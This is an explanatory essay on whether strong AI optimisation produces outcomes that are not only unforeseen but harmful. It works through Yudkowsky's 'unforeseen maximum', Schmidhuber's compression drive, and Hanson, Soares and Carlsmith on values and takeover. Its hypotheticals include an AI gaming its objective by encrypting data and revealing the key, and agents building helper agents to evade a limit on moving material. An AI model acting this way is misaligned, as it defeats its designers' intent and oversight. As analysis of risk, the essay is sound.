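# Novelty and harm in arguments that strong AI optimisation produces bad surprises

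## How strong optimisation leads to outcomes nobody foresaw

Optimisation is a search through a set of options for the one that scores best by some standard, as when engineers look for the best shape for a wing. Some people argue that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could do great damage, roughly because a powerful optimiser will find options its designers never thought of, so it will produce outcomes that nobody foresaw, and those outcomes will be bad. The reasons for expecting surprise are fairly good. Whether they are also reasons for expecting harm is a separate question, which is easy to miss because the best-known examples involve both.

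Suppose a traveller wants a pleasant trip from Manchester to Rome and asks a booking site for the cheapest ticket. The journey she ends up having is an outcome, meaning the state or history of the world that results from a choice. The outcome space is the set of all outcomes that anyone could physically bring about. An optimiser's objective, written U, is whatever it scores options by, which for the booking site is price. The traveller would also like to sleep, to arrive on the day she planned and to keep her luggage. An outcome's true value, written V, is how good it is by the standard of the people judging it. For her, price is a proxy, an objective that stands in for true value because the two agree in the cases she knows. She has flown this route with three airlines, all direct and tolerable, and the cheapest of the three was the best buy.

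The site, however, compares many thousands of combinations of flights. This is strong optimisation, which means searching very many options and picking the one that scores highest, or nearly highest, on the objective. The ticket it picks may well involve two nights on airport benches, even though the software has worked perfectly. She trusted price as a guide after comparing only three flights, but the site used it to choose among thousands of combinations.

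### The unforeseen maximum

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI safe, named this pattern and defined it semi-formally in *Unforeseen maximum*. It appeared on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles, many of them by Yudkowsky. The options in his definition are policies, or plans of action, written π. A policy's score is its expected value, E[U | π], which is the average of U over the ways the policy might turn out, weighted by their probabilities. "Argmax" means the policy with the highest score.

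1. A designer thinks through a set of policies, $\Pi_N$, and finds that one of them, $\pi_1$, has the highest expected U: $\operatorname{argmax}_{\pi_i \in \Pi_N} \mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi_i] = \pi_1$. She concludes that an AI which maximises U will probably carry out $\pi_1$.
2. She also judges that $\pi_1$ is good by her own lights: $\mathbb{E}[V \mid \pi_1] > \mathbb{E}[V]$. So building the AI looks like an excellent idea.
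3. The AI searches a different set, $\Pi_M$. It contains $\pi_1$, but it also contains a policy $\pi_0$ that the designer never considered and that scores higher on U: $\operatorname{argmax}_{\pi_k \in \Pi_M} \mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi_k] = \pi_0$. This is a problem if $\pi_0$ is far worse than $\pi_1$ in true value: $\mathbb{E}[V \mid \pi_0] \ll \mathbb{E}[V \mid \pi_1]$.

Whether a crude objective does harm depends heavily on how many options the optimiser has. In a talk at Stanford, abridged as MIRI's *AI Alignment*, Yudkowsky borrowed the enchanted broom from the film *Fantasia* and imagined a robot whose objective is 1 if a cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. If the robot could only fill the cauldron or leave it empty, this very crude objective would do no harm, because the full cauldron would still get the top score. Once the robot can also keep pouring, the objective no longer singles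 out the result people wanted, because it doesn't penalise flooding the floor.

Yudkowsky's standard example comes from a 2001 proposal by the researcher Bill Hibbard. Hibbard suggested that engineers build simple machines that learn to recognise human happiness in faces, voices and body language, then hard-wire what those machines had learned into more intelligent machines as their emotional values. He intended the more intelligent machines to make people happy. Yudkowsky answered that a sufficiently capable AI could get far more smiles by converting all the matter within its reach into tiny molecular smiley faces.

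Hibbard thought this absurd. He replied that a superintelligence would recognise expressions better than any human and would not be fooled by a microscopic picture of a smiley face. Yudkowsky gave two answers in *Magical Categories* (2008). The first was that examples do not settle where a category ends. A training set of smiles, frowns, cats and boats fits a concept of "smile" that includes the molecular faces as well as it fits one that excludes them, and which concept a machine learns depends on how it generalises. The second was that even a machine that learned exactly the boundary Hibbard would draw could fix a real human face in a permanent smile and start making copies. The second answer is more relevant here because the machine recognises smiles perfectly and its highest score still comes from an outcome Hibbard had not considered. But it is a thought experiment that assumes the machine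 has its own nanotechnology, so it illustrates the schema without being evidence of how any actual system behaves.

### Schmidhuber's compression goal

The other stock example has more technical substance. Jürgen Schmidhuber, an AI researcher at the Swiss institute IDSIA, holds that curiosity, art and science all come from one drive. Compressing data means storing it in fewer bits by exploiting a regularity in it. For example, a million repetitions of "01" can be stored as a short instruction. An agent makes compression progress when it discovers a regularity that lets it shorten its record of past experience. Schmidhuber's *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) equates interestingness with the rate of this progress.

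He presented the idea at the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, in October 2009. A live report in The New Atlantis (2009) describes his robot in a dark room, bored because it has nothing left to compress, and his caricaturist who catches a famous face in a handful of lines. According to Arbital, he also proposed the gain in compression as the best and most moral utility function for an AI. (That ethical claim rests on Yudkowsky's account; The New Atlantis describes only a theory of what art, science and intelligence consist in.)

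In the question period, Yudkowsky suggested a different way to score well. The AI could build a device that encrypts a highly regular stream of 1s and 0s with a random key, shows the AI the result and then reveals the key. Before the key arrives, the stream looks like noise, and the AI has to store it bit by bit. Afterwards, the AI can compress the whole record to almost nothing. It can repeat this as often and on as large a scale as it likes. Schmidhuber had deliberately excluded pure noise from what counts as interesting, because his agent seeks data with regularities it does not yet know. An encrypted string of 1s is exactly that kind of data. In the schema, $\pi_1$ is "do art and science" and $\pi_0$ is "encrypt a dull stream and reveal the key".

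Looks (2010), in *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, worked through a similar example that bears on whether $\pi_0$ really scores higher. He credited it to Steve Rayhawk. A pseudorandom number generator, a program whose output passes for random, turns a short seed of n bits into a very long sequence. An agent without the seed has to store the whole sequence, but one that reads the seed can store the seed and the generator instead. The saving grows without limit as n grows.

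Looks then found that the argument depends on how much running time counts. If the agent counts only the length of its compressed record and ignores the time needed to unpack it, the gain vanishes, because even without the seed it can store a short stretch of the sequence together with the instruction "try every seed until one fits". If running time carries a small penalty (one that grows only with its logarithm), the gain is small too. But Schmidhuber designed his principle for agents with limited computing power, which cannot try every seed, so the claim about U still holds for them. For the claim about V, Looks did no calculation and simply remarked that most people would find such progress very uninteresting.

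### Why the best-scoring option tends to be extreme

On the argument so far, the overlooked option could still be just a slight improvement on something already on the designer's list. Yudkowsky gives a reason to expect something odder in a hypothesis he calls edge instantiation, which is that for most objectives people might write down or teach, the maximum will lie at an edge of the space of solutions and look to us like a weird extreme.

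Arbital's *Edge instantiation* uses the smiley faces to explain the mechanism. An AI that maximises the number of smiles it makes from a given amount of matter has to make each one as small as possible. This drives size to its lower limit, even though size was never part of the objective. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has observed more generally that maximising some features of a solution tends to push the features left out of the objective to extreme values. This is a stronger point than saying that instructions are ambiguous, because an optimiser that picked at random from everything that counts as a smile would sometimes pick an ordinary one, while an optimiser that picks the maximum always ends up with an extreme one.

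An agent can go to extremes even if its objective has a maximum score, as when the task is to fill a cauldron. Yudkowsky argued that an agent maximising its expected score may still do so to make success more certain. If four buckets of water give a 99.9% chance of a full cauldron, building helpers that keep refilling it might give 99.99%. Forbidding a particular excess may not help either. An agent told to move no more than 50 kilograms of material may build other agents, within its allowance, that move the rest. These cases make the tendency plausible but don't prove it, and Yudkowsky claimed only that it holds for many classes of problem.

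He also said explicitly that the difficulty rests on two assumptions about values. One is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that high intelligence is compatible with almost any goal, so a capable system will not automatically pursue what its designers intended. The other is that human values are too complex for a short formula. If they were simple, he noted, designers could write V down in full, and the most extreme option would be the one they most wanted. This concession is important because it means that an option at the edge of the space may be extremely good. Whether it is depends on how V compares with U there, not on the geometry of the search.

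### Predicting the win without predicting the moves

A second reason to expect surprises is that an observer usually cannot predict every move of a more skilled player. Anyone who could do that for Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, could play as well as it did by making the predicted moves. Its builders therefore had to give up predicting its moves, although they could be confident that it would steer the game towards a win. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* names this state of mind after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who found that he could not write convincingly about characters much cleverer than himself. As a player gets stronger, an observer becomes more confident that it will win but less sure how. The exceptions are domains so simple that the observer already knows the best play, such as noughts and crosses.

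This also applies to people. In his essay *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines a friend driving him to the airport in an unfamiliar city. Yudkowsky cannot predict any of the turns, but he is quite sure that they will arrive.

Another thought experiment from Arbital shows that whether an opponent's surprising move is bad news depends on how the move was chosen. Suppose you are playing Deep Blue and assign a probability to each of its possible next moves. If there are 20 legal moves and you have no idea which it will choose, you might give each 5%. A second player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to your probabilities, so your forecast of the next move is the same for both players. But when Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, you should expect to do worse than before, because it has probably found a strength in the move that you missed. When RandomBlue makes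 the same move, you should expect to win sooner, because the move is probably a poor one.

To tell whether an improbable move is cause for worry, you also need to know how skilled the player is and what the player wants. Deep Blue's surprises are bad for its opponent because in chess one side's win is the other's loss. The friend's unexpected left turn is good for the passenger because they both want to get to the airport. In both cases the surprise is evidence that the optimiser has found something that serves its own objective well. It is evidence about V only if you also know something about how that objective relates to V.

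### Two clauses in one definition

An unforeseen maximum combines two claims: the designer did not consider the option, and the option is low in V. The search argument supports only the first. Because $\Pi_M$ contains $\pi_1$, the best score in $\Pi_M$ cannot be lower than the score of $\pi_1$, and the more options it holds that the designer never examined, the more chances there are for one of them to score higher. This reasoning does not involve V. If the inequality in the last formula were reversed, so that $\pi_0$ was far better than $\pi_1$, the schema would still be consistent, but it would describe a pleasant surprise.

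Some surprises of this kind are pleasant. Yudkowsky (2015) gives an example in *Cognitive uncontainability*, though he was making a different point. Someone in the 11th century who wanted a cooler house might have thought of running river water over nearby surfaces, but would not have recognised a sketch of an air conditioner as a solution. Nobody at the time could have foreseen the air conditioner, yet it scores higher on the objective, and most people with a hot house are glad of it. The traveller might have been similarly lucky if the cheapest ticket had turned out to be a direct flight from a small airport near her home.

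The smiley faces and the encryption device serve as examples because they meet both parts of the definition, so they cannot show how often the two parts go together. Yudkowsky does not claim that they do. He makes low V a separate condition in his schema, and in the same article he points to a further thesis that V has a narrow peak in the space of achievable outcomes, which would help to satisfy that condition. Retellings of the argument can easily leave out that extra premise.

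An outcome can be unanticipated without being undesirable. It is unanticipated if a particular forecaster did not consider it beforehand or gave it very low probability. It is undesirable if its true value is low compared with a stated baseline, here the outcome the designers forecast.

1. A strong optimiser searches far more options than its designers considered, and it picks the one that scores highest, or nearly highest, on U.
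2. The designers probably did not consider that option.
3. The outcome will therefore probably be unanticipated.
4. The outcome will therefore probably be undesirable. **(This is the step that needs support: steps 1 to 3 concern U and what the designers considered, and none of them mentions V.)**

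## Unanticipated, unfamiliar and undesirable outcomes told apart

People often call the same event "surprising", "strange" and "bad", so it is easy to switch between these words in an argument without noticing. But whether an outcome is unanticipated depends on who was forecasting, whether it is unfamiliar depends on what people have lived through, and whether it is undesirable depends on a standard of value and a baseline for comparison.

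### Three definitions

Let $H_F$ be the set of possibilities that a forecaster $F$ considered before the choice, and let $P_F$ be the probabilities $F$ assigned to them. An outcome $o$ is unanticipated by $F$ if $o \notin H_F$ or $P_F(o) < \varepsilon$, for some small threshold $\varepsilon$. The definition only works if $o$ is a kind of outcome rather than one exact history of the world. Otherwise it would count even an ordinary seating of 180 passengers on a plane as unanticipated, because any particular seating had a tiny probability beforehand.

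An outcome is unfamiliar to a group of people if it is unlike anything they have experienced. Unfamiliarity is a matter of degree, and it depends on which similarities count. A town on Mars would resemble a town on Earth in that people lived and bought bread there, but almost everything outdoors would be different. Whether an outcome is unfamiliar does not depend on whether anyone predicted it. Settlers who had trained for years might know exactly what to expect, but the town would still be unlike anywhere they had been.

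An outcome $o$ is undesirable, by a standard $V$ and compared with a baseline $b$, if $V(o) < V(b)$. Changing the standard or the baseline can change the verdict on the same outcome. For example, in 2016 the Go program AlphaGo astonished professional players with move 37, which was bad for its opponent and good for its builders.

An outcome can be unanticipated, unfamiliar or undesirable without being the other two. A traveller who finds an old friend in the next seat did not anticipate it, but sitting beside a friend is familiar and pleasant. The end of smallpox was unfamiliar, because nobody had ever eradicated a human disease, but health workers had spent years working towards it and almost everyone welcomed it. Deaths from influenza are undesirable, but they are neither unfamiliar nor unanticipated.

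Harm can also be unfamiliar without surprising anyone. Writers on AI risk have long used the example of a machine that turns all available matter into paperclips, which is similar to Yudkowsky's example of molecular smiley faces. They have described it so often that someone who had read them would recognise it at once if it began. She would find it terrible and unlike anything she had lived through, but she would have anticipated it if she had taken the possibility seriously.

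The sociologist Robert Merton, who introduced the phrase "unanticipated consequences" in 1936, warned against assuming that unforeseen consequences must be undesirable. Later writers mostly replaced "unanticipated" with "unintended", which blurs another distinction, because people often foresee consequences they do not intend. A doctor who prescribes a drug, for example, knows about the side effects and accepts them for the sake of the cure.

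The unfamiliar and the unanticipated are connected, because people forecast from experience. Thomas Schelling, an economist who worked on military strategy, wrote in his foreword to Roberta Wohlstetter's book on the attack on Pearl Harbor that planners tend to "confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable" (reproduced in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise*, 2018). A possibility they have not considered seriously looks strange to them, so they think it improbable and see no need to consider it seriously. Schelling thought the attack was hardly a reckless choice once Japan had decided on war.

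This circular reasoning helps to explain why American planners failed to anticipate an attack that Japanese planners had worked out in detail, but it doesn't explain why the attack did harm. The attack did harm because the Japanese navy was trying to cripple the American fleet, just as Deep Blue's moves hurt your position because it is playing against you.

### Four meanings of "bad surprise"

A surprising outcome may be bad because it is worse than what someone forecast, the present world, the best attainable future, or a world with nobody in it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the designers' forecast has a value of 100, the present world 10, the best attainable future 1,000 and the empty world 0. The table compares each of these with two outcomes, a comfortable but monotonous future worth 60 and a lifeless wasteland worth 0.

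| Baseline | Value of baseline | Monotonous future (60) | Lifeless wasteland (0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty world | 0 | Better | Equal |
| Present state | 10 | Better | Worse |
| Designers' forecast | 100 | Worse | Worse |
| Best attainable | 1,000 | Worse | Worse |

The monotonous future would disappoint its designers and waste most of what was possible, yet it would be a great improvement on today. With the numbers above, a strong optimiser produces something far worse than its designers forecast, but we are still better off than we would be without it. Someone who argues that such a shortfall would be a disaster, and that we would therefore be better off without the optimiser, has changed baselines. She first compares the outcome with the forecast and then with the world as it would have been otherwise. The change is easy to miss because "disaster" could refer to either comparison.

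Yudkowsky's definition of an unforeseen maximum requires the AI's policy, $\pi_0$, to be far worse than the one the designer had in mind. It does not require that $\mathbb{E}[V \mid \pi_0] < \mathbb{E}[V]$, which would make $\pi_0$ worse than what she would have expected otherwise. The AI's policy could therefore fit the definition and still leave everyone better off than if nobody had built the AI. The comparison with a world without the AI is the one that matters when deciding whether to build it. The present state is only a rough substitute for that world, which would change too.

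The inhabitants of the monotonous future miss out on 940 units of value they could have had, even if they live better than we do. People can therefore also draw a conclusion that is too reassuring, that nothing has gone wrong because those lives are better than ours.

In 2022, Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, sorted possible futures into seven bins using several explicit baselines. A future is a "strong utopia" if it realises at least 95% of the possible value. It is "pretty good" if it falls short of utopia but is at least as good as filling the reachable universe with lives like those of fairly happy people in 2022. The two "dystopia" bins are for futures worse than an empty universe.

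He then considered a future in which humans never build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, and no aliens interfere. He gave the two utopian bins about four-fifths of the probability, though he called his odds rough and unstable. He still described this future as a huge tragedy, because a friendly superintelligence could have made things much better. A reader who heard only the word "tragedy" would probably picture something worse than the present.

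### Strange good futures in the case for AI risk

The best-known proponents of the case for AI risk do not dislike strange futures in general, as you would expect if their case came from a dislike of strangeness. In *Eutopia is Scary* (2009), Yudkowsky imagines Benjamin Franklin arriving in the early 21st century. He thinks Franklin would probably agree that life had improved, but would also be amazed, disgusted and frightened. He expects a successful future to affect us in the same way, and to discomfort us because it is better, not because it has a hidden flaw or was reached by evil means. He thinks futures that go wrong will probably be "just blank".

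Yudkowsky had tried the idea out on himself by inventing a better world in which he would be out of place. Whenever he thought of an arguably good idea that offended him, he added it. People in this world have no science textbooks, and they don't discuss science in public because that would spoil it for others, like giving away the ending of a film. This offended Yudkowsky, who cherished the idea of science as public knowledge. Yet the finished world attracted him more than any of his serious proposals, which he had designed to look sober and safe.

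He does not conclude from any of this that a shocking idea is likely to be good, and he calls "I shock you therefore I'm right" an annoying non sequitur. He says that very few discomforts come from things getting better, because the great majority of possible changes lead towards disorder. Someone could accept everything he says about Franklin and still reject this claim about most possible changes.

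Soares went further in 2022, writing that the best possible future would probably look unrecognisably alien, with new sorts of minds that realise human ideals better than our present brains can. He wants our descendants to have values that would bewilder him, as children's values have always bewildered their parents. He would also be glad to meet an alien species, even though humans would control a smaller share of the universe as a result.

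He ranks a future with friendly superintelligence highest, followed by one that unaided humans make, one that a random alien species makes, and lastly one with misaligned AI (AI that doesn't aim at what we would ideally want). This ranking doesn't follow strangeness either, since the first future would be far stranger than the second.

He nevertheless expects catastrophe by default, and his grounds concern what an AI would come to want:

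- **Values come from somewhere.** Soares holds that no standard of value exists independently of minds, so when people call a future good they rely on something in human brains. This includes the wish to be fair to very different minds. That wish has complicated and specific content, and an agent built differently has no particular reason to share it.
- **Evolution may produce some overlap.** Aliens who evolved under pressures like ours might care about some of the same things. Soares thinks that humans came to care about strangers partly because our ancestors depended on people outside their families and could not calculate the exact advantage of each interaction. Engineers train AIs by gradient descent, which means adjusting a system's internal numbers step by step to improve its score. He expects this to produce far less overlap.
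- **Consciousness may be an accident.** Soares suspects that human consciousness depends on quirks of our evolutionary history. He gave about a 90% probability that, among hundreds of unrelated superintelligent AIs, fewer than 1% would be conscious.

The outcome he fears is therefore a monotonous universe with nobody there to enjoy it. He denies that he is complaining like a jealous parent whose child enjoys the wrong things. His grounds are open to challenge, because the claim about consciousness rests on a model that he did not set out in full, and he compared AI training with evolution only at a very general level. But any mistake he has made is about what AIs will value, and he has not confused strange outcomes with bad ones.

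Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the subject in *Losing the Future*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say that the future need not look like the present and that they do not much mind whether our descendants have two eyes or five. They worry that joy will disappear from the part of the universe that Earth can reach. They argue that the main reason to expect any feature of life in the distant future is that some agent wants it there. Their best guess is that efficient thinking does not require consciousness, in which case an AI that does not value consciousness has little reason to create any.

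If forced to make up a number, they would put the chance that a superintelligence would care about consciousness at significantly less than 50%, and the chance that it would care about happy experiences even lower. They would not be shocked if an AI did care, so they treat the empty future as likely but not certain.

Yudkowsky and Soares also discuss a more hopeful case, in which AIs do value happiness and fill the galaxies with copies of the smallest brain that can feel maximum pleasure. They think this would probably be an incomprehensible tragedy relative to the richer future that could have been. Their explicit baseline here is the best attainable future, which leaves open whether this outcome would be worse than the present. Someone who believes that only pleasure matters might rank it above every alternative.

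But they also call such futures "dystopian". In 2022, Soares reserved that word for futures worse than an empty universe, and they give no argument that endless pleasure would be that bad.

### Is the fear of AI a fear of the future?

The economist Robin Hanson thinks most fear of AI is really fear of the future. In 2023 he wrote that people are vaguely optimistic about the future until someone describes it in plausible detail, which makes them deeply uncomfortable. They usually reassure themselves that it is all science fiction, but chatbots such as ChatGPT made this harder by giving many people a sudden glimpse of what might be coming.

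His argument starts from three assumptions about cultural change:

1. Human beings are culturally very plastic.
2. Over the last 100,000 years cultures have changed greatly, at rates that roughly followed the pace of technological and economic change.
3. That pace will probably rise greatly, more than fiftyfold, within the next century or so.

If these claims are right, our descendants will soon have values, beliefs and behaviour very different from ours. Safety researchers call an AI "unaligned" if its goals differ from ours, so our descendants will be unaligned in that sense too. If the change is fast enough, they will live alongside us and have more power than we do. Anyone who fears AIs because their values will differ from ours should therefore fear our human descendants for the same reason.

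Hanson thinks most people would have voted against most of the changes that made the modern world if they had understood them beforehand. He cites nuclear power, which the public rejected about fifty years before he wrote, when it believed it could see the nuclear future vividly. He suggests that if change has been good on the whole, this may be partly because most people didn't know what was coming.

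Hanson made the charge of prejudice more directly in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), which attributes the hostility partly to an aversion to metal minds and partly to fear of change, "inflamed by our ignorance" of what future AIs might be like. His review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), has a title that mocks their conclusion. It paraphrases them as arguing that it is hard to predict from how a mind developed what it will want in new circumstances. On this view, nobody could have predicted from evolution that humans would want ice cream or sex with contraception, and nobody can predict what today's AIs will want once they are powerful enough to kill us. If that were the whole argument for catastrophe, it would still need a reason to think that unpredictable wants will be harmful.

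The obvious reply is that being killed is not just another change. Readers told Hanson that he had left the death of all humans off his list of differences between the two scenarios, and that many people who fear AI are enthusiastic about technology in general. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes the same point in an essay on Hanson's accusation that people "other" AIs, or treat them as an out-group. If Bob differs from you in that he likes murder, you have good reason to keep him away from power, and liberal tolerance does not require otherwise. But people have often mistaken harmless differences for murderous ones, and Carlsmith thinks we should be very wary of doing it again.

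Carlsmith also argues that people fear AIs more than they fear future humans because they think AIs are more likely to kill everyone or overthrow governments, and more likely to have values that would make the future nearly worthless. The accusation that this extra fear is mere partiality succeeds only if both beliefs are false. Hanson argues that designers and competition will shape AIs to think and act roughly like humans, because AIs will have to fill roles made for humans, and that law and social pressure will restrain AIs as they restrain people.

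Carlsmith thinks both points need more argument, because an AI can do a human job without having anything like human values, and laws that protect humans may not hold once AIs have most of the hard power. One reader of his essay defended Hanson by arguing that AIs might not act together, just as clever people do not band together against everyone else. Another reader answered that the result could look much the same to humans even if the AIs were divided.

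Hanson does not claim that his default future is safe. He says it is far from assured that older minds could retire peacefully and live off their investments. He also asks his critics how sure they are that human descendants will not kill earlier generations. The question is fair, but his three assumptions do not answer it, because they support only the claim that descendants will have different values, not that they will kill anyone.

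It is also unclear whether our descendants would differ from us as much as AIs might. Hanson complained that people who presume they have more in common with future humans can barely say why. Soares's account of evolution offers a reason, since our descendants would inherit bodies and emotions with the same long history as ours. A strong version of Hanson's view would have to hold that culture can override most of that inheritance. Carlsmith points out that if it can, anyone who wants the future to have value would naturally conclude that they should worry more about future humans, rather than less about AI.

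### The reversal test

The bias Hanson accuses people of closely resembles status quo bias, for which Bostrom and Ord (2006) propose a test in *The Reversal Test*. They define status quo bias as an inappropriate preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. They cite, among other evidence, a survey of Californian electricity customers, who chose between combinations of price and reliability. Of those with reliable service, 60.2% preferred to keep it and 5.7% preferred the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. Of those with unreliable service, 58.3% preferred to keep it and only 5.8% preferred the reliable service.

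Their test applies when people think that changing some quantity would be bad, as when critics of genetic enhancement say that raising human intelligence would do more harm than good. You ask them whether lowering it would be good. If they think that would be bad too, they are claiming that the present level is a local optimum, meaning that a small change in either direction would make things worse. Most values of a quantity are not local optima, so it would be a coincidence if the present one were, and the critics owe an explanation. If they have none, there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

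Bostrom and Ord accept that people sometimes have a good reason to resist a change. The burden of switching may outweigh the benefit, as perhaps it would if the United States went metric. Risk may also be a reason, but only if the expected losses exceed the expected gains, because uncertainty includes the chance that things turn out much better than anyone foresaw. They imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, debating whether to raise its intelligence to our level. Its members could not have foreseen literature, humour or science, but that would have been a poor reason to refuse.

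Hanson's complaint holds up under this test when applied to fears of cultural change. Suppose someone thinks it would be bad if values changed as much in the next three centuries as in the last three. If she is glad they have changed as much as they have since the 1720s, she needs to explain why the present is the right place to stop. She may be able to, but otherwise her view looks like attachment to what she knows.

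The fear of mass death easily passes the same test. People who think more deaths would be bad also think fewer would be good, so they are not treating the present number as ideal. Soares's view passes too, since he thinks keeping roughly the present kind of civilisation for ever would waste most of the future's potential. The test therefore separates two fears that Hanson tends to treat as one.

It can also be used against Hanson. Bostrom and Ord discuss the objection to genetic engineering that one generation should not gain more control over the next, and they ask whether the objector would want it to have less. Someone who opposes attempts to steer our successors' values can similarly be asked whether it would be better if parents and schools had less influence over children's values than they do now and, if not, why today's amount is right.

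A second version of the test helps show why this is reasonable to ask. Bostrom and Ord imagine that poison in the water supply is about to damage everyone's intelligence, and a permanent gene therapy can exactly offset the damage. Most people would want the therapy. Years later the poison begins to disappear, and people will become cleverer than before the poisoning unless they prevent it. Hardly anyone would add more poison. Yet if they don't, they will end up in the same position as if they had taken the therapy when there was no poison.

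The story involves two kinds of status quo, the present level of intelligence and whatever will happen if nobody intervenes. Someone who wants to preserve today's culture may be biased towards the first, while someone who thinks that values should be left to drift may be biased towards the second. Hanson might reply that attempts to control future minds have their own dangers, such as tyranny. That would be a proper answer to the test, but he would have to argue for it.

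Bostrom and Ord note that the test gives a less definite verdict on very large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely to contain a local optimum than a narrow one. This limit matters here because an AI that took control of the world would make many large changes at once. Clarke (2016) argues that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord suppose, and that they overlooked a way to meet its burden of proof. Passing the test removes one reason to distrust a judgement about mass death, but it doesn't make mass death any more likely.

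### Present taste or judgement after reflection

Even if we could forecast an outcome perfectly, we would still have to judge whether it was good. Bostrom and Ord separate uncertainty about what will happen from uncertainty about how to evaluate it, and think we face both in almost every important decision. To evaluate an outcome, we also have to decide whose standard to use, and which point in their thinking to take it from.

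The simplest standard for undesirability is present taste, meaning what people now like and dislike on first acquaintance. This would make "undesirable" mean almost the same as "unfamiliar", because experience shapes taste and people often dislike unfamiliar things at first. By this standard, our world would have been undesirable to Franklin on the day he arrived, and Hanson's future descendants would almost automatically be undesirable to us. It would then be easy to infer that a strange outcome is a bad one, but the inference would establish very little, because people could have made the same complaint about most of the changes we now consider improvements.

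The alternative is to ask what people would think after learning more and reflecting for longer. Yudkowsky's version, coherent extrapolated volition, is roughly what humanity would want if we knew more, thought faster and were more the people we wished we were, with everyone's wishes counting equally.

Carlsmith uses the ancient Greeks to show why this matters. Hanson encourages us to be glad that the Greeks didn't fix our values in advance. Carlsmith answers that almost any beings will be glad of the process that gave them their values. If we accidentally created a future full of creatures devoted to maximising suffering, they too would be glad we had not interfered. A better question is whether the Greeks themselves, after reflection, would be glad they had not made our values more Greek. If someone could have persuaded Aristotle that slavery was wrong, then preventing its abolition would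 have been a mistake by his own standards.

Hanson denies that reasoning had much to do with how values changed. If he is right, the Greeks might be horrified by our values even after full reflection, though Carlsmith suspects that Hanson overestimates their horror. And if we left the future alone, as they did, we would be accepting a world that would horrify us even after we fully understood it. Carlsmith asks why that would be good. But he admits he is still uneasy about trying to control the values of future people, and he thinks Hanson is right to draw attention to this.

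The reflective standard keeps "undesirable" apart from "unfamiliar", but it is much harder to apply because people cannot check what they would think after ideal reflection. It is also hard to tell reflection from habituation. As Yudkowsky developed his offensive world, he began to wonder whether abolishing textbooks might be a good idea, and he found the place so seductive that he had to make an effort to resist it. He may have been learning something about his values or just getting used to the idea. People might also reflect carefully and still disagree, as they probably would about galaxies full of tiny, blissful brains.

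The choice of standard makes little difference for some outcomes, such as the killing of all humans. Nearly everyone would reject that on first hearing, and it is hard to think of facts that would change most people's minds. The choice matters most for a future full of flourishing people whose customs disgust us. That future is undesirable by present taste as soon as someone describes it, but a critic using the reflective standard would have to show that we would still object once we understood how those people lived and why.

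## The argument that most possible outcomes are worse than familiar ones

One way to get from surprise to harm is to argue that good outcomes are rare. The world could be arranged in far more ways than anyone has experienced, and almost all of them may contain nothing that people care about. If so, an optimiser that isn't aiming at what people care about would have to be extraordinarily lucky to produce something good. The premises are:

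1. The outcome space is vast.
2. Nearly all of it is worse, by human standards, than the familiar region, which is the part close to what people have lived through.
3. A strong optimiser whose objective U differs from true value V will pick an outcome that is no better, as far as V is concerned, than one drawn at random from the whole space.
4. The outcome will therefore probably be worse than the familiar region.

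Premises 1 and 2 alone prove nothing about AI. Nearly every possible sequence of letters is gibberish, but novels aren't, because novelists don't choose letters at random. Most legal moves in a difficult chess position may be blunders, but Deep Blue will still find a good one. An optimiser that scored outcomes by V itself would search the same mostly bad space of outcomes and pick the best one. The rarity of good outcomes therefore can't explain why one optimiser does harm and another does not. That depends on premise 3, the claim that the optimiser's choice is effectively random.

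Premise 3 is equally harmless without premise 2. If most outcomes were pleasant, a random one would probably be pleasant too.

### Where the premises come from

Yudkowsky defends the pessimistic conclusion in *Value is Fragile*, on the site Read the Sequences. He claims that a future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless it is shaped by a goal system that inherits human values reliably and in detail. The essay mostly states this conclusion and leaves the supporting arguments to his earlier posts, but it describes three imaginary minds that each lack one human value.

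The first mind has no sense of boredom, so it finds one excellent experience and replays it forever. Another wants the feelings that humans enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything real. It feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend without having done either. The last values everything humans do except conscious experience, so it makes real discoveries that nobody is there to enjoy. Yudkowsky admits that he doesn't know whether this last mind is possible. He thinks that losing any one of these values would ruin the future, but he doesn't think this is true of every human value.

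Yudkowsky argues that only a limited amount of boredom is useful, so a successful mind need not get bored the way people do. Someone new to a city has good reason to try several restaurants before settling on a favourite. Once further searching is unlikely to turn up anything better, an efficient agent will eat at the same place every night. People still go elsewhere because they want some novelty for its own sake, which Yudkowsky considers a peculiarity of how humans evolved.

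Yudkowsky also answers people who would rather let the future go its own way, hoping that whatever replaces human values will be alien and beautiful. An inventor may abandon an old design rule to build a better mousetrap, but she does so because she has a higher standard for what makes a good one. If she abandons every standard, she will end up with a heap of wood shavings. He argues that changing our values for the better likewise requires a criterion of "better", that this criterion exists only in human brains, and that without it we should expect "moral noise".

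Carlsmith supplies the step from a wrong objective to a random outcome. In the essay that follows his discussion of Hanson, he looks for a formal argument that value is fragile, and sketches the closest thing he has found. Suppose an objective is slightly wrong but correlates with true value among a restricted set of options. Extreme optimisation searches a much larger space, and there the correlation breaks down. Learning that an outcome has the highest possible score would then tell you nothing about its true value, so you should expect the average for the whole space:

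$$\mathbb{E}[V(o^*) \mid U(o^*) = \max U] = \overline{V}$$

Here $o^*$ is the outcome the optimiser picks and $\overline{V}$ is the mean true value of a random point in the space. Yudkowsky would find a random arrangement of matter and energy boring, and anyone who agrees should expect $o^*$ to be disappointing.

Carlsmith says that the argument is not airtight, and that its supporters need to say much more about when and why the correlation breaks down. *Formalizing the fragility of values*, for example, accepts that small changes in values usually have small effects.

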